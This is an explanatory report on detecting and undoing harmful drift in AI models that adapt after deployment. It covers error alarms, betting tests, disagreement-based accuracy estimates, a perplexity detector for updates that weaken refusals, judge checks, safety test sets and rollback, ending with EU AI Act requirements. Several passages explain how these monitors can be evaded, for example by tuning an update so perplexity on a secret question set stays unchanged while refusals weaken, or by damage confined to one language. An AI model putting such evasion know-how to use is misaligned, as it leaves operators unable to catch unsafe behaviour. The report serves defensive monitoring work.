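An operator can delete a bad memory or restore old weights only after noticing that something has gone wrong. Deployed systems rarely receive correct answers to compare their outputs with, so researchers have looked for substitutes. Some methods estimate a model's overall error rate from its uncertainty. Others test whether an update has made harmful answers more likely, which is closer to what an assistant's operator needs to know.

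### An alarm for a rising error rate

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, designed an alarm for models that keep adapting. It tracks the running test risk, the model's average expected loss so far:

R̄ₜ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₜ) / t

Rₖ is the expected loss on batch k for the model as it stood when that batch arrived. If a wrong prediction has a loss of 1 and a correct one has a loss of 0, the running risk is the average error rate since monitoring began. The alarm should go off when this rate exceeds the original model's error rate on ordinary data by more than a chosen tolerance, usually five percentage points.

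Even with correct answers, repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 64% chance of at least one in 20 independent checks. Schirmer and colleagues therefore used a confidence sequence, a series of bounds wide enough to hold at every step simultaneously. The operator can check after each batch, and the chance of any false alarm over the whole stream stays below a fixed limit, which the researchers set at 20%. The guarantee assumes independent inputs, so successive messages in one conversation would violate that assumption.

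To do without correct answers, the method uses the model's uncertainty, which is 1 minus the probability of its top class. It flags an input when this uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The true error rate is then

error rate = flagged share − false flags + missed errors

where false flags are correct predictions that the method flagged, and missed errors are wrong ones that it didn't. Only the flagged share is visible during use. But the operator can measure false flags on labeled ordinary data before deployment, and use that figure in a lower bound:

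error rate ≥ flagged share − false flags on ordinary data

The bound is valid if false flags on the new data don't exceed false flags on ordinary data plus missed errors on the new data. Here is how it works in three invented cases:

| | Ordinary data | Shifted data, model unsure of its mistakes | Shifted data, model confident in its mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | 25% | 48% | 10% |
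| False flags | 8% | 12% | 2% |
| Missed errors | 3% | 7% | 35% |
| True error rate | 20% | 43% | 43% |
| Lower bound | 17% | 40% | 2% |

With a tolerance of five points, the alarm should go off above 25%. It goes off when the model is unsure of its mistakes but not when it is confident in them. The assumption holds in both cases because missed errors make it easier to satisfy. It therefore protects against false alarms but not against missed errors, so the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the model is working.

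Tent adapts a model by minimizing the entropy of its predictions. Schirmer and colleagues point out that this tends to lower the model's uncertainty over time, which would make a fixed uncertainty threshold useless. Their method therefore runs each adapted model on 1,000 ordinary labeled examples and picks a new threshold that best separates its correct predictions from its mistakes.

### Results on shifted data and collapsed models

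In tests with the adaptation methods Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT, the alarm did not go off on ordinary ImageNet pictures or on satellite images where the error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance. Under the most severe noise, it went off within 25 steps for every method. By contrast, treating the model's uncertainty as its error rate missed the problem in all but one case of an illustrative test.

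They then caused a collapse by running Tent with a very high learning rate on mildly noisy images. After a few steps, the model gave every image the same class, and the alarm went off shortly afterward. The alarm could have failed, because the monitor relies on the collapsed model's outputs. It probably worked because the threshold is recalibrated on labeled ordinary examples. With 1,000 classes, a collapsed model is wrong on nearly all of those examples too, so the new threshold would flag almost everything.

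An assistant that stops refusing harmful requests would be harder to catch, because such requests are usually too rare to raise the overall error rate by five points. The operator would have to track them separately, which requires labels or a judge to identify them.

The running average also delays the alarm. Suppose a model's error rate is 20% for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 60%. The average takes another 143 batches to pass 25%, even without a statistical margin. If the jump comes after 10,000 batches, it takes 1,429. Restarting the average would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

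Operators also can't confirm the method's main assumption without labels from the shifted data. In the experiments, the assumption held except for small violations early on and a lasting one for the unadapted model under severe noise. For methods that adapt only a classifier's last layer, uncertainty separated correct and wrong predictions so poorly that the alarm failed under severe shifts. Using an input's distance from the nearest class's typical features gave a tighter bound.

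### A betting test for changes in confidence

Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, treated monitoring as a betting game. For each input, their method computes u, the share of ordinary inputs on which the original model's entropy was lower. If nothing has changed, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The method starts with one unit of play money and bets that u will be above or below 0.5:

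new wealth = old wealth × (1 + ε(u − 0.5))

The stake ε lies between −2 and 2 and depends only on earlier inputs. If nothing has changed, the bets break even on average, and the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. At ε = 1, an input with u = 0.9 multiplies wealth by 1.4, while an input with u = 0.1 multiplies it by 0.6. Nine inputs in a row with u = 0.9 raise wealth to about 21, which is strong evidence of a change.

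The test reacts quickly, even to slight brightening of images, but a change in confidence isn't necessarily harmful. A different mix of harmful and legitimate requests could trigger it even if the assistant handled each request as well as before. The test can also miss a change that makes the model more confident on some inputs and less on others, because this betting rule responds only to the average of u.

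Bar and colleagues also use the bets to adapt the model. They update it to match the entropy values seen on ordinary inputs, rather than to minimize entropy. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, a vision transformer adapted this way reached 67.4% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for EATA and 51.7% without adaptation. They suggest using the monitor to decide when to reset the model. But adaptation reduces the change that the monitor measures, so the alarm can stop even if some predictions are still wrong.

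### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

*AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) estimates accuracy directly. It runs each input through the adapted model ten more times, randomly switching off some of the model's activations each time. If these predictions often differ from the normal one, the model is probably making many mistakes. Under certain assumptions about calibration and independence, the disagreement rate equals the error rate.

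A collapsed model breaks this rule because it agrees with itself while being wrong. AETTA therefore increases the estimate when predictions concentrate on a few classes:

estimated error = disagreement × (E / E_max)⁻³

E is the entropy of the average prediction over a batch, and E_max is its value when all classes are equally common. Suppose a ten-class model's predictions disagree with each other only 1% of the time, but the model assigns an average probability of 91% to one class and 1% to each of the others. The ratio E/E_max is about 0.22, so the formula multiplies the disagreement by 97 and gives an estimated error rate of about 97%.

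The correction matters most when adaptation raises the model's confidence. On a changing stream of CIFAR-100-C images, accuracy collapsed under both Tent and EATA. Accuracy estimates based on average confidence were off by 58 points for Tent and 77 for EATA, while AETTA's were off by about 6 and 4. Both methods were training the model to be confident, so an operator monitoring confidence could have mistaken the collapse for an improvement.

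AETTA would need changes before it could monitor refusals, because its correction treats balanced predictions as normal. By that standard, a healthy assistant that refuses 1% of requests looks collapsed. With two classes, the formula would multiply the assistant's disagreement rate by about 1,900, so a rate of 0.05% would produce an estimated error of 95%.

Both this correction and Schirmer's recalibration can also miss damage that affects only a small group of inputs. For example, if an assistant begins confidently answering harmful requests in Swahili, its results on labeled English examples may stay the same, and its overall refusal rate will barely change.

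### Checking whether harmful answers became more likely

Antonelli and colleagues, who found that prompt training can weaken refusals, also proposed a detector for this damage. It measures a model's perplexity on compliant answers to harmful requests before and after an update. Perplexity is low when the model predicts a text well. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, for example, the perplexity is 20. An update that makes the model more likely to comply should lower its perplexity on these answers.

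The operator keeps a private set of 100 harmful questions, each with the opening of a compliant answer. After each update, the detector takes these steps:

1. Subtract the new perplexity from the old one for each answer.
2. Divide the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops.
3. Flag the update if the result exceeds a threshold chosen for that model.

Suppose an update causes drops of 12, 8 and 4 on three answers. The average drop is 8 and the standard deviation is 4, so the score is 2. If another update causes drops of 12 and 2 and a rise of 8, the average drop is 2 and the standard deviation is 10, so the score is 0.2. The thresholds in the study ranged from 0.56 to 0.91, so the detector would flag only the first update. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a higher score to a consistent drop than to a large drop on only a few answers.

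Antonelli and colleagues tested the detector on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The harmful updates trained an adapter on examples supplied by an attacker, and the benign ones used ordinary instructions or math problems. The researchers chose the thresholds using half of the updates and tested them on the other half. The detector flagged every harmful update and at most 2% of the benign ones.

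The test had only 49 harmful and 50 benign updates per model, so the true miss rate could still be several percent. As with TIM's detector, false alarms could outnumber correct ones when attacks are rare. If one update in a thousand is harmful, a 2% false-alarm rate would mean about 20 false alarms for each correct one.

The detector depends on the private set staying secret. An attacker who knew or guessed its contents could add a penalty that keeps perplexity on the set's answers unchanged while weakening refusals elsewhere. A public set of similar questions might be enough to design such a penalty. The study drew its set from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, so an operator would have to write new questions.

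The experiment also didn't include prompt training without an attacker, the case in which some models lost refusals by accident. That damage might not lower perplexity as consistently. Still, the detector has an advantage over monitors that react to bad outputs, because it inspects only the weights and an operator can run it before the updated model answers anyone.

### When broken outputs look unsafe

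Operators can also have a judge read the model's answers, but adaptation can produce text that misleads the judge. After a few steps of training on a single example, some models repeated the prompt, wrote gibberish, or began with "Sure, here is" but never gave harmful content.

Antonelli and colleagues added 50 such outputs to 300 answers that people had already labeled. Their judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, called all 50 unsafe, and its accuracy fell from 91.0% to 78.0%. They then added validity checks, which count broken answers as safe:

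| Validity check | Broken outputs still called unsafe | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 78.0% |
| Fixed rules for repetition, copying and similar faults | 5 | 90.9% |
| Language model | 0 | 88.0% |
| Language model told that answers may be cut off | 0 | 92.3% |

The fixed rules missed well-formatted answers with unfilled placeholders. The basic language-model check caught them but also rejected some real harmful answers because the benchmark had cut them short. Adding information about the cuts to the checker's input fixed this. The judge's final accuracy of 92.3% includes the 50 broken outputs, which it now classified correctly. It did not improve on the original 300 answers, where it still made 27 mistakes.

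Counting broken outputs as safe is sensible when measuring attacks, but it could keep an operator from noticing that an update has damaged the model. A model that produced only gibberish would get a perfect safety score. A monitor should count safe, unsafe and broken outputs separately, since a jump in broken outputs is itself a reason to undo an update.

### A fixed test of 200 harmful prompts

The most direct check is to run the same safety test after every update. Suppose an operator tests 200 harmful prompts, and the number of unsafe answers rises from 4 (2%) to 12 (6%) after an update. At the same rates, live traffic with 100 harmful requests among 100,000 would produce six unsafe answers instead of two. The overall error rate would rise by only 0.004 percentage points, far too little for a general accuracy monitor to detect.

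Whether the increase is more than luck depends on which prompts changed. If the four original failures remain and eight new ones appear, all eight changes are in the same direction, and chance would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. If the update fixes the four original failures but causes 12 new ones, the changes split 12 to 4, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The operator should save the result for each prompt, not just the total. Sampling several answers per prompt would also help, because a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

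The total can also hide damage concentrated in one group of prompts. Suppose 20 of the 200 prompts are in Swahili, and unsafe answers to them rise from one to nine, while the other 180 prompts produce three unsafe answers both before and after the update. The overall rate is only 6%, but the assistant now answers 45% of the harmful requests in Swahili.

Judging errors can be as large as the change being measured. In the benchmark of 300 answers, Antonelli's judge wrongly called 21 safe answers unsafe (7% of the total). When only 12 answers are flagged, a person can read them all, along with a sample of those the judge called safe.

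More frequent testing produces more false alarms. A company that tests a new version every five hours, as Cursor does, would get a false alarm about every four days if each test had a 5% chance of one. A stricter cutoff reduces false alarms but misses smaller changes. A sensible compromise is to run a larger second test whenever the first result looks suspicious.

The set also needs harmless prompts, to catch an update that makes the assistant refuse everything. It covers only the languages, attacks and tools that its creators thought of. Adding recent human-labeled requests would keep it relevant. Keeping the original prompts as a separate group would still allow comparisons over time, as long as nobody trains the model on them.

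### Choosing how to undo an update

An operator who finds a problem can reject the update, return to a saved version, reset the model completely, or confine the change to one session. These options differ mainly in how much useful learning they sacrifice:

| Response | What it undoes | What the operator loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the update | One change, before release | Any benefit of that change | Small losses can pass every test |
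| Return to a checkpoint | Everything learned since then | Later improvements | The operator must find when the damage began |
| Reset to the original | All adaptation | All repairs | The original failures return |
| Isolate to one session | Effects on other users | Shared learning | The session itself remains exposed |

**Rejecting an update** is the only one of the first three that can prevent a harmful answer before anyone sees it. The operator should compare each candidate with the original model as well as the previous version. If eight updates each add one unsafe answer in 200, each increase looks like noise, but together they raise the unsafe-answer rate from 2% to 6%.

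**Returning to a checkpoint** preserves earlier improvements if the operator has saved enough versions. The last good version may be much older than the alarm, since monitors detect damage late. If the rate of unsafe answers stays high once it has risen, the operator can search for the first bad update by repeatedly testing the middle version in the remaining range. With 32 saved updates, five runs of the 200-prompt test are enough to find it.

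The checkpoint has to include everything that adapts. If the operator restores CoTTA's student but keeps its slowly updated teacher, for instance, training on the teacher's outputs could bring back the old mistakes. For an agent, the operator has to restore the memory and tools to the same point as the weights. The operator also has to remove the inputs that caused the damage before adaptation resumes, or the model may learn the same thing again.

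**Resetting to the original model** is simpler and works even if no recent version is trustworthy. Resetting after an alarm, rather than on a schedule, can preserve useful adaptation until something goes wrong. Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues reset a model when its last five accuracy estimates were lower than the previous five, or when an estimate fell below a floor such as 20%. This raised accuracy by an average of 11.7 points across six adaptation methods, compared with 5.1 points for resetting after every batch and 8.7 for resetting whenever the type of corruption changed. An operator wouldn't normally know when the corruption type changed.

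Resets are most useful for unstable methods. Alarm-based resets raised accuracy by 36.8 points for Tent and 48.6 for EATA, but lowered it by 5 to 6 points for SAR, RoTTA and SoTTA, which was built for noisy streams.

**Isolating a change** works best when the operator plans for it before updates from many users mix in shared weights. The prompt training that Antonelli and colleagues studied discards its changes after each response, so it needs no rollback. But discarding an update can't undo a harmful response the user has already received, so even a short-lived update needs a check before the model answers.

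### What EU law asks of systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI for certain listed uses, such as biometrics, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. An ordinary chat assistant doesn't become high-risk just because it adapts.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce, as far as possible, feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. It also calls for measures against data poisoning where appropriate and lists backup or fail-safe plans among the ways to make a system robust.

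A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the act's requirements. *Article 43* makes an exception for changes from continued learning that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. *Recital 128* explains that this covers systems that automatically adapt how they carry out their functions. The 2026 amendments also changed Article 43, but the Commission's online text doesn't include them yet.

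A provider could plausibly set out the update rule, the safety tests and the conditions for rollback in advance, though what a model will learn from live users is harder to predetermine. Technical standards may clarify this, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by the report's October 2026 update. Providers also need a plan for monitoring their systems after release. The Commission must publish guidance on these plans by 2 September 2027, according to the amended law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

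The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterward, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
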